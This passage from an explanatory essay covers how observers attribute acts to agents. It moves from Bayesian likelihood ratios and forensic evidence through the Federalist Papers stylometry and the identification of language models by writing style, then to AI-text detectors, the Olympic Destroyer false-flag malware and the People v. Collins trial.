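# Inferring Who Acted, and Why, from the Effects of Actions

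## What an observer sees and what has to be inferred

Attribution is the judgement that a particular agent brought about a particular effect. Everyone makes such judgements, usually without noticing, as when a parent works out which child finished the biscuits. Detectives, insurance assessors, historians studying an unsigned letter and analysts who investigate computer break-ins make them for a living. The observer typically arrives after the act, which often nobody recorded, and cannot see what the agent had in mind. The observer can see only the effect and sometimes traces of how the agent produced it. The basic reasoning is much the same whether the agent is a person, an organisation or an AI system working with little supervision.

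Much confusion comes from failing to separate the questions of who caused an effect, what that agent was trying to do, and whether the agent is to blame.

### One lunchbox, three questions

Priya comes in on Monday and finds that her lunchbox has gone from the office fridge. It is in the bin.

Suppose a colleague saw Tom throw away someone's food from the office fridge on Friday evening. The colleague knows who did it, but not whether Tom was clearing out old food or getting back at someone after an argument. Now suppose nobody saw it happen, but every unlabelled container is gone, every labelled one is still there, and the shelves are clean. Almost everyone would conclude that the person was cleaning out the fridge, but anybody with a key to the building could have done it.

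Whether someone is to blame is a separate question from who acted and why. If the whole office had agreed to throw out unlabelled food on Fridays, Priya has no complaint against whoever threw hers away, even if she doesn't know who did it or whether they cared about hygiene or just wanted the shelf space. Without that agreement, she could be certain that Tom did it and was only cleaning, and they could still disagree about whether he should have asked first.

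Experiments suggest that people keep these questions partly separate. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who behave identically. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a child and faces at least two and a half years in prison. To find out what drives such judgements, Cushman wrote short stories in which he independently varied whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted the harm, and whether the harm happened. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner's hand either burns or doesn't. Some participants rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and others rated how much blame the agent deserved.

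The agent's belief accounted for 62% of the variability in ratings of wrongness, desire for 21% and the actual outcome for only 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%, so the outcome mattered much more to blame than to wrongness. Participants even gave a little blame to agents who had neither wanted nor expected any harm. However, Cushman told participants what Jenny believed and wanted, whereas a real observer has to infer both.

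The questions also depend on one another. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that people blame people rather than physical events, so an observer who starts from a broken window has to establish that an agent broke it before blame makes sense. (A gunshot wound already strongly implies that a person was involved.) That order is sensible, but Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a less sensible "backwards inference" in which the outcome of an act shapes what people conclude about the mind behind it. If Priya's lunchbox had held something irreplaceable, Tom might well look more spiteful to her, although the loss is not evidence about his motives unless he knew what was in the box.

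### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Evidence for any of these answers is either direct or circumstantial. Direct evidence is testimony about the act or a recording of it. Circumstantial evidence supports a claim only through a further inference. The Ninth Circuit's *Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, gives the example of someone who wakes up to a wet sidewalk. They may conclude that it rained overnight, but a garden hose left running could also explain the water. California's instruction for civil juries, in Justia's *CACI No. 202. Direct and Indirect Evidence* (2003), contrasts a witness who saw a jet cross the sky with one who saw only its white trail.

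Both instructions, with good reason, let the jury decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, whether direct or circumstantial. The law in these courts doesn't treat circumstantial evidence as inherently weak, even though "merely circumstantial" means weak in ordinary speech.

A fingerprint on a safe is circumstantial evidence of burglary, because someone still has to infer that the owner of the finger touched the safe on the night in question and not on an innocent visit the week before. For this reason, *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) arranges the hypotheses in a case into a hierarchy, in which the claim that a certain person left a mark is at the "source level". Fingerprints are reliable evidence at that level, though less reliable than their reputation suggests. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025)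 reports two tests of examiners that a US presidential advisory council considered well designed. The false positive rate was 0.17% in the FBI's 2011 test. In a 2014 test by the Miami-Dade police, it was 4.2%, or 0.7% after removing 35 probable clerical errors, which the council thought improper to remove after the fact. The examiners knew they were being tested, so the rate in casework could be higher.

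An eyewitness provides direct evidence but can be sincerely mistaken. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes the case of Uriah Courtney, who received a life sentence for the abduction and sexual assault of a 16-year-old. The victim and a passer-by both identified him at trial without hesitation. But when the victim first looked at the police photographs, she had called his picture only the "most similar", said she was not sure, and put her confidence at 60%. Both witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five other men in the array had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. After he had served eight years, circumstantial evidence corrected the identifications when a new DNA test on the victim's clothing excluded him and led to a man who lived near the scene.

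Courtney's case is one of many. DNA testing has exonerated more than 375 convicted people in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 70% of those convictions. That figure covers only convictions already known to be wrong, so it isn't an error rate for eyewitness identifications, which the police may use in tens of thousands of cases a year. But these cases show that direct evidence also requires an inference, from "the witness says that it was him" to "it was him", and that this inference can be wrong even when the witness is honest and certain.

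### How much a piece of evidence should move an observer

If the label "circumstantial" doesn't fix the strength of evidence, something else has to. The usual answer comes from Bayes' rule, which has a convenient form for comparing two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, in the light of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

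The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds an observer gives the first hypothesis against its rival before counting this evidence. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, on the left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of how relevant a piece of trial evidence is.

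Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* gives an example from a board-game murder. If Professor Plum were the killer, there is a 25% chance he would have used a knife; for Mrs White the chance is 5%. The victim was killed with a knife, so the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of Plum, whereas a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The knife favours Plum even though he would probably have chosen another weapon, because evidence can support a hypothesis that made it unlikely if the rival hypothesis made it even less likely.

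The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) give a medical example in which one person in 15,000 has a condition, and a certain feature of the eyes occurs in 70% of those who have it and 7% of those who don't. Seeing the feature multiplies the odds of the condition by ten, but that raises them to only about 1 to 1,500.

Neglecting the prior odds leads to what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The National Academies illustrate it with a blood type that 30% of people have. Suppose the police find such blood at a crime scene and arrest a man who has it. An innocent man would have a 30% chance of matching, but that doesn't mean this man has a 30% chance of being innocent. If nothing else connects him to the crime, he is just one of about 300,000 people who would match in a city of a million.

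### Evidence about a kind of agent, and evidence about one agent

The blood type is class evidence, which narrows down who acted to a kind of agent but not to one agent. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, gives the width of a screwdriver's tip as another example. A scratch on a window frame that fits a screwdriver in a burglar's bag also fits every other screwdriver of that width. Linking evidence, such as a matching record or a credential that only one agent held, ties an act to that particular agent.

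Likelihood ratios make the difference fairly precise. Class evidence can count heavily against everyone outside the class, but between two members of the class the ratio is about 1, so it can't help an observer choose between them. Its weight also depends on the size of the class, which people often don't know. The National Academies quote the legal scholar Margaret Berger on the example of a witness who saw someone flee in a yellow jacket. Courts let a jury hear that the defendant owns a yellow jacket without asking how many there are in town. Jurors can roughly guess that number, but they have much less basis for estimating how common a pattern of scratches on a bullet is.

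Class evidence accumulates. If each of three features occurs in one person in ten, and they occur independently, only one person in a thousand has all three. But the features may not be independent. Yellow jackets, steel-capped boots and a certain make of van may all go with one employer, and then the second and third features add little to the first. The National Institute of Justice says that it usually takes a considerable combination of class evidence to equal a single item that points to an individual.

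The weak point of linking evidence is its assumption that only one person fits it. A password ties an act to its owner if nobody else had it. Even fingerprints are less conclusive than most people suppose. According to the National Academies, the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in 2017 that examiners may well be able to rule out most of humanity as the source of a print, but have no scientific basis for estimating how many people remain. Strictly speaking, a fingerprint match is therefore class evidence, for a class that is probably tiny but of unknown size.

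### The explanation that nobody listed

So far, we have compared only hypotheses that someone thought to list. An invented example shows what happens when that list is too short.

A file disappears from a shared drive. Two people, A and B, had an obvious opportunity to delete it. Before looking at how it was deleted, an investigator gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and someone else 0.2. She then finds that the person typed a command where most users would click, and also removed the backup copy. A rarely works like that, so she puts the probability of this manner of deletion at 0.02 if A did it. She puts it at 0.20 if B did it and 0.05 if someone else did. She multiplies each prior by the matching probability, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.08, to get the posterior.

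| Who deleted the file | Prior | Probability of this manner | Product | Posterior | Posterior with only A and B listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 75% | 85.7% |
| Someone else | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 12.5% | left out |

The last column shows the probabilities she would have reached if she had never considered an outsider. B rises from 75% to about 86% without any new evidence, entirely because the outsider's row is missing.

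The odds form makes this easy to miss. The odds of B against A are 6 to 1 in both versions, because the prior odds of 3 to 5 and the likelihood ratio of 10 involve only A and B. It is a mistake to read those odds as a six in seven chance that B did it, unless it must have been A or B. *Bayes' rule, odds form*, a tutorial that also uses a murder example, avoids this mistake by keeping 8% of the prior for "other hypotheses".

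Forensic DNA work can avoid leaving out explanations by comparing two hypotheses that cover every possibility. In *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013), the hypotheses are that the suspect and the perpetrator are the same person and that they are different people, so one of them must be true. The second hypothesis is still difficult to assess because it includes everybody else in the world. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) points out that "not guilty" covers many explanations, each of which needs its own weight and its own probability for the evidence.

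This is why the 0.05 for an outsider is the least certain number in the table. The investigator can watch how A and B work, but she can't watch a person she hasn't thought of. If an outsider were as likely as B to delete a file this way (an intruder who knows the system, say), the 0.05 would become 0.20, B's probability would drop to about 55% and the outsider's would rise to 36%. If outsiders would almost never do it, at 0.01, B's probability would be 83%. Her guess of 0.05 may be poor, but leaving out the row amounts to giving outsiders a prior of zero, which is a worse guess. Updating on more evidence can't correct it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

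The 75% concerns only who deleted the file. If B deleted it, B may have been tidying up or hiding something, and may have had every right to do either. Legal standards of proof differ a great deal on what 75% would justify doing about B.

The FBI made the short-list mistake in a real case in 2004. After the train bombings in Madrid, its examiners attributed a fingerprint from the case to Brandon Mayfield, an American attorney. They had searched a database that returns the stored prints most similar to the one in question, and according to the National Academies, they probably went wrong by assuming that the true source was among the top candidates. The print came from a suspect in Spain who was not among them, and it was very similar to Mayfield's. The FBI withdrew the identification after examining the suspect's fingerprints, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Mayfield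 had by then spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised to him and his family.

A longer list of candidates only partly solves the problem. A larger database is more likely to contain the true source, but also more likely to contain a stranger with a very similar print. When 125 fingerprint agencies took a proficiency test that included two pairs of very similar prints from different people, the false positive rates were 15.9% and 28.1%. These rates may not apply to casework, because the prints weren't a random sample of what database searches return, but they are many times higher than the rates in the two general tests of examiners.

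## Identifying an agent by its style

Like a fingerprint, the way a person does something can help identify them because they reveal it without meaning to. In the earlier example of the deleted file, the culprit typed a command where most users would click, which gave the investigator a clue. Stylometry is the measurement of such habits in texts.

### Why small words beat striking ones

Common words such as "of" and "by" are usually better evidence of who wrote a text than the favourite phrases or odd metaphors that people tend to look for first. Even a short essay contains dozens of these common words, and hardly anybody notices how often they use them. A striking phrase is rare, so most texts won't contain it, and it often reflects the subject more than the writer. The writer has probably noticed it too, and so has anyone who wants to imitate the writer.

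Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, reports the standard advice to count features that are frequent and "relatively immune from conscious control". He adds that this advice had hardly changed in over forty years, although John Burrows, a leading researcher, had begun to look for evidence in less frequent words as well.

The advice draws heavily on a study of the Federalist Papers, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers, historians generally agree that Jay wrote 5, Hamilton wrote 43, Madison wrote 14, and Hamilton and Madison wrote 3 together. Hamilton and Madison each had a claim to the other 12. Neither man hurried to settle the matter, probably because some of the essays argued for positions that their authors later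 opposed. The lists attributed to Hamilton came out after his death, and Madison waited another decade before publishing his own.

In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a book on whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed Federalist papers. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) summarizes their work. Conspicuous features of style didn't distinguish the two men, because both wrote in the ornate style fashionable at the time. In 1941, Mosteller and a colleague had found that even their average sentence lengths were nearly the same, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

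Words with a definite meaning were no better for telling Hamilton from Madison. "War" is absent from 23 of the 48 Hamilton texts in the study and 15 of the 50 Madison texts, yet it occurs at least 14 times per thousand words in one text by Hamilton and two by Madison. The count depends mostly on whether the text is about war. Mosteller and Wallace therefore preferred function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that writers use on any subject.

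They also tested this preference. In a preliminary study, they used about half of the known texts to choose words that separated the two authors, then tried the same words on the second half. They measured the separation in standard deviations, so a higher number means the authors are easier to tell apart. A group of more meaningful words, such as "innovation" and "vigor", scored 2.7 on the first half but only 0.9 on the second. A group of mainly common function words fell from 3.5 to 2.5, and the single word "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8. The test on the second half showed that the meaningful words had done well at first largely by luck.

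### From word counts to odds

"Upon" was the best single word they found. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

To turn a count into evidence, an investigator needs the probability of that count under each author's habits. If an author uses a word at an average rate of $\mu$ per thousand words, then a paper of $w$ thousand words should contain it about $w\mu$ times. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing it exactly $x$ times:

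$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-w\mu}\,(w\mu)^x}{x!}$$

Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with the word "also". If Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, the expected counts in a 2,000-word paper are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the probability of each actual count and the resulting likelihood ratio.

| Times "also" occurs | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
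|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 1.6 for Hamilton |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.368 | 1.2 for Madison |
| 2 | 0.0758 | 0.184 | 2.4 for Madison |
| 3 | 0.0126 | 0.0613 | 4.9 for Madison |
| 4 | 0.00158 | 0.0153 | 9.7 for Madison |

Four uses would be unlikely from either man, but nearly ten times as likely from Madison as from Hamilton. By Bayes' rule, a reader who started with even odds should now favour Madison by about 10 to 1, while one who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1.

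The absence of a word can be stronger evidence than its presence. At the rounded rates for "upon", a 2,000-word paper should contain an average of about 6 uses if Hamilton wrote it and about 0.33 if Madison did. The same formula gives the chance of finding none as about 0.0025 for Hamilton and 0.72 for Madison, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1 in Madison's favor.

These calculations assume that we know each author's true rate, but we can only estimate it. The known texts contained about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, in which "also" occurred just 26 and 80 times. A word chosen because it seems to separate two authors will also usually separate them less well in other texts. Mosteller and Wallace dealt with this by moving the estimated rates closer together, from 0.28 and 0.70 per thousand words to 0.31 and 0.67. Even this small change reduces the ratio for four uses of "also"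 from about 18 to about 11.

The final analysis used 30 of 165 candidate words. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, as if the words were independent, combined many weak pieces of evidence into a very strong one. Eight ordinary words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together contributed more than "upon" did.

Mosteller and Wallace first ran the method on all 98 texts whose author they knew, and their preferred model got every one right. It then favoured Madison as the author of all 12 disputed papers, in most cases with odds of more than a million to one.

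They did not believe odds of that size, and their reasons may be the most useful part of the study. Some were mathematical. Writers vary their habits from one essay to the next more than the Poisson formula allows, and for one Hamilton text, switching to a formula that allows more variation changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. Words also aren't quite independent of one another. After they corrected for such problems, the odds for Madison were about 80 to 1 for paper No. 55, the weakest case, and 800 to 1 for No. 56, the next weakest.

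They also worried about what they called "outrageous events", which the model left out. Hamilton might have written the papers and Madison heavily revised them, or someone might have blundered in the calculations. They thought heavy revision unlikely, since it would have had to bring dozens of word rates into line with Madison's habits. But once such possibilities are given due weight, they say, odds of even thousands to one may be a bit extreme. These possibilities correspond to the row missing from the table of suspects in the deleted-file example. However well 30 words separate Hamilton from Madison, the final confidence can't exceed the confidence that one of them wrote the paper alone and in his usual way.

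Editors did make smaller changes. The newspaper version of paper No. 58 contained an "upon" that is missing from the book edition used for most of the counts. Restoring it lowers the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, but they remain in the millions because the attribution doesn't depend on any single word.

### When the author may be nobody on the list

The study had favorable conditions. Historical records had already narrowed the candidates to two men, both of whom had left plenty of writing. Nearly all of it was political argument for the public, like the disputed papers. The method also worked on essays from outside the Federalist series, though some versions of the simpler model narrowly attributed one of Madison's to Hamilton. These results don't show how well the method would work on very different kinds of writing, such as personal letters.

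The condition that there are only two candidates matters most. If a third person who never used "upon" had written a 2,000-word essay on the same subject, the ratio for that word would still favor Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

One way to guard against this is to check whether the text would be normal for the favoured candidate at all. Mosteller and Wallace did this in their preliminary study, and paper No. 20, one of the three joint papers, didn't look much like either man's work. There was only about a 2% chance of a score so far in Madison's direction if Hamilton wrote it, and about a 1.5% chance of a score so far in Hamilton's direction if Madison did. Madison's notes suggest that he borrowed a good deal of the paper from another writer, possibly the English diplomat Sir William Temple, so the score may reflect a third man's prose. Joint authorship could also produce a score in the middle,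 and Mosteller and Wallace left the question open.

This check detects outsiders only if they write differently from everyone on the list, so an outsider who happens to write like Madison would pass. That is unlikely when there are two candidates and a good historical record, but it is the main worry with an anonymous message on the internet. Nerbonne says that most applications of authorship techniques are too uncertain for broad use in criminal or civil proceedings.

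### Telling language models apart

Language models also have stylistic habits, and their writing is far easier to collect than an eighteenth-century politician's. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a neural network to identify which model wrote a response, using 10,000 responses per model, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

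They then damaged the texts in various ways to find out where the evidence was. The classifier was trained afresh on each damaged version, with these results for the five chat models:

| What remained of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
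| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

The second row is consistent with Mosteller and Wallace's work. Word choice alone identifies the model nearly nine times in ten, without word order and therefore without any argument or sentence structure. The models differ partly in how often they use the most common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four. Other differences are more noticeable, such as ChatGPT's tendency to open with "Certainly".

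The classifier could tell which model wrote a text even after paraphrasing, but it had learned from thousands of paraphrases by the same rewriting model. An investigator who doesn't know how somebody reworded a text has no such samples, so rewording may still hide which model wrote it.

The classifier also did much worse with close relatives. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could hardly distinguish between responses from the same model at different sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. All five chat models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the exact figures are out of date, but the method can be applied to any model that an investigator can query. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) treats the textual fingerprints as a settled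 finding and examines the same question for systems that handle more than text.

Sun and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem of the missing candidate. They left one model out of the training, then gave the classifier that model's responses. The classifier could choose only from the models it knew, so every attribution was wrong. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT and the rest to other models on its list. These errors could not have been predicted from the 97% accuracy figure.

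The errors may have leaned towards ChatGPT because developers often train models on text that other models produced, and the trained models pick up its style. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead trained copies of a single model on the output of two others, they could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model's style is therefore partly evidence of what it was trained on.

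Even correctly identifying the model provides only class evidence, because thousands of people may be using the same model at once and its style doesn't reveal which of them instructed it. Attributing an act like the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which a later section covers, requires finding out whose system it was as well as which model it ran on.

### When honest writers share the style

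Most people who look for a machine's style in a text want to know whether a person wrote it. This is harder in one respect than telling Claude from Gemini, because "human" covers every writer in the world, including those whose prose resembles a model's.

Early detectors of AI-written text often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly, but on average they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

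The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people who have a limited vocabulary in a second language and keep to phrases they are sure of. The detectors were picking up a real feature of machine text, but many more writers share that feature than the detectors' makers had allowed for.

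Current detectors are much better on unaided human writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Half of the admissions cycles they studied came before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, and GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from those cycles. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. However, they counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero rated it as AI-written with high confidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and a competitor, Pangram, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither detector made a mistake.

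A detector can make no mistakes in 200 attempts and still have an error rate above zero. If it wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts, it has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would flag about 150.

Detectors also differ in how often they label text as AI-written. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first among seven detectors and GPTZero second. It found that another commercial detector, Originality.ai, caught more AI text but also mislabeled more human text as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article as AI and GPTZero labeled it as human.

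The bigger difficulty now is text that a person wrote and a model then touched up. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 abstracts of academic papers, some from 2013–15 and some from 2023–25. They had a model reword each abstract and write a new one from the article itself. They then put all the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text so that detectors won't flag it. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged.

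| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts reworded by a model | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts written by a model, 2023–25 | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All the model's 2023–25 versions, after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

We can't read the second row as an error rate, because some of those researchers had probably used AI. But Pangram flagged 27% of recent abstracts in theology and only 2% in chemistry, which is suspicious. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or they may just use more of the long, academic words associated with high scores.

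Likelihood ratios make it clear what a flag is worth. As evidence that a model had some hand in the wording, a flag from Pangram is strong, since it flagged most of the model's texts and none of the 306 older originals. As evidence that a model wrote the abstract from scratch, rather than rewording one that a person had written, it is nearly worthless: 97.3% divided by 80.1% is a ratio of about 1.2. For GPTZero the ratio is about 1.8. A university that permits AI editing and forbids AI authorship needs exactly the distinction that the flag doesn't provide. (The rewording in this experiment went further than correcting grammar, so lighter help might set off fewer flags.)

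The last row makes things worse for honest students. The detector would almost always have missed a student who set out to cheat and used this humanizer, but it would often have flagged one who used AI to polish their own work. Not being flagged is therefore weak evidence of innocence, at least where people have a reason to hide.

Human editing can also change the scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors' scores for 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. The author and content stayed the same, but the scores fell for some detectors and rose for others. For 7 of the 13, the change was large enough to matter in practice.

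*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but an AI detector can't show comparable evidence for its verdict. A person suspected of using AI therefore has little evidence to dispute. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports that both detectors and people mistake the writing of autistic authors for AI.

People are not a safe substitute for the software. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge a set of essays, about half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Among the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classified about 68% as AI-written, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essay's quality and whether it really was AI-generated.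 An honest applicant whose style resembles AI writing may therefore lose marks without anyone accusing them or giving them a chance to respond.

### When somebody copies the style on purpose

The wrongly flagged writers weren't trying to look like machines. Forgery is a different problem because forgers choose what evidence to leave. Nerbonne reports some optimism among scholars that literary forgers will give themselves away through their most common words, which they don't think to imitate. The best-documented recent example of a forged style comes from malicious software, and its forgers gave themselves away in a similar way.

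On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program spread through the organisers' computers. It shut down display screens and Wi-Fi, and took the website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. It also disabled the gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer.

Within days, security companies had found resemblances to the work of different countries. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, an account by researchers at the security company Kaspersky, describes what followed as "attribution hell". One firm announced links to Chinese hacking groups, while others pointed out similarities to programs from Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. Newspapers, citing anonymous US officials, reported that Russia was responsible.

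Several of the resemblances were a matter of shared style. Two components of the program shared code with other malicious software because they all used the same freely available password-stealing tool. The commands for deleting backups resembled those in NotPetya, an earlier attack, but security blogs had discussed those commands, so anybody could have copied them.

Kaspersky's researchers then found what looked like much stronger evidence in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's standard tools usually insert when building a Windows program. It lists the tool versions used and how many pieces of the program each one produced. Few people know that it exists. The Rich header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in known Lazarus software, and it matched no other file, harmless or malicious, that Kaspersky had seen.

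The header could match because Lazarus built the program, because someone else built it and the match is a coincidence, or because someone else copied the header. An investigator who considered only the first two explanations would take the match as close to proof, since such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. But a perfect match is also what we should expect from a copy. If there was a one in fifty chance that some other attacker would plant this clue, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than about 50, however exact the match and however rare the header. The chance of forgery limits the strength of any forgeable evidence in the same way.

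The researchers had reasons to suspect forgery. Lazarus normally protected its components with passwords of 30 or more characters, but the password here was "123". The motive was also strange, because the sister of North Korean leader Kim Jong-un attended the opening ceremony. According to a technical follow-up on Securelist, the match had seemed "too good to be true" from the start.

To test their suspicion, the researchers compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its startup code could only have come from the 2010 version. The researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different header. They concluded that someone had deliberately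 copied the Lazarus header.

They also found a second version of the file-wiping component, uploaded from France on the day of the attack. Its timestamp was almost two hours after the attack on the ski resorts began. This version no longer waited an hour before shutting a computer down, and its Rich header was genuine, apparently because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

So the forgers had copied a feature they knew analysts might examine but overlooked the startup code, which they had no reason to think about. Words like "of" and "by" are better evidence than a favourite phrase for the same reason. A more careful forger could have built the whole program with the old tools, and this check would have found nothing wrong.

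Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus and made it more likely that the attacker wanted Lazarus to be blamed, but that attacker could have been almost anybody. It could even have been Lazarus, planting a fake clue to itself for investigators to discover and dismiss. Securelist calls this far-fetched, since the attackers couldn't have known whether anyone would look closely enough to spot the forgery. Some of the attackers' methods, such as their choice of services that accept bitcoin, resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-language group. Kaspersky's researchers declined to name Sofacy as the culprit because someone might have been framing it too.

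Governments later named a culprit. In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. It accuses two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) adds that the GRU had tried to pose as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, which would explain some of the early confusion. No court had tested the charges when the department announced them. The announcement lists what each officer allegedly did but not how investigators connected him to it, so an outside reader can't tell whether style played a part in the case.

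## When circumstantial evidence is enough to blame someone

Juries sometimes convict people of murder on circumstantial evidence alone, usually on several clues that would not be enough individually. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how the clues are related and on how many innocent people would fit them all, and courts have made serious mistakes about both.

### Multiplying clues

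As the earlier example of yellow jackets and steel-capped boots showed, several clues may add little to one another if they tend to occur together. For any two clues, the chance of finding both by coincidence is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where the last factor is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ is present. If the clues are independent, that factor is simply $P(B)$. If everyone with feature $A$ also has feature $B$, it is 1 and the second clue adds nothing, however rare it is in the general population.

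The best-known case of breaking this rule began in June 1964, when somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who had a yellow car and roughly fitted the description. But Brooks couldn't identify Janet at the trial and had never seen the driver, and the neighbour had been unsure of Malcolm at a police line-up.

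The prosecutor tried to fill the gap with mathematics. He called an instructor from a state college to explain the product rule, then supplied the probabilities himself. An encyclopedia entry on *People v. Collins* lists them:

| Feature | Prosecutor's probability |
|---|---|
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| White woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| White woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
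| Yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

These multiply to 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor invited the jury to infer that the chance the defendants were innocent was only 1 in 12 million, and said the true figure was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants.

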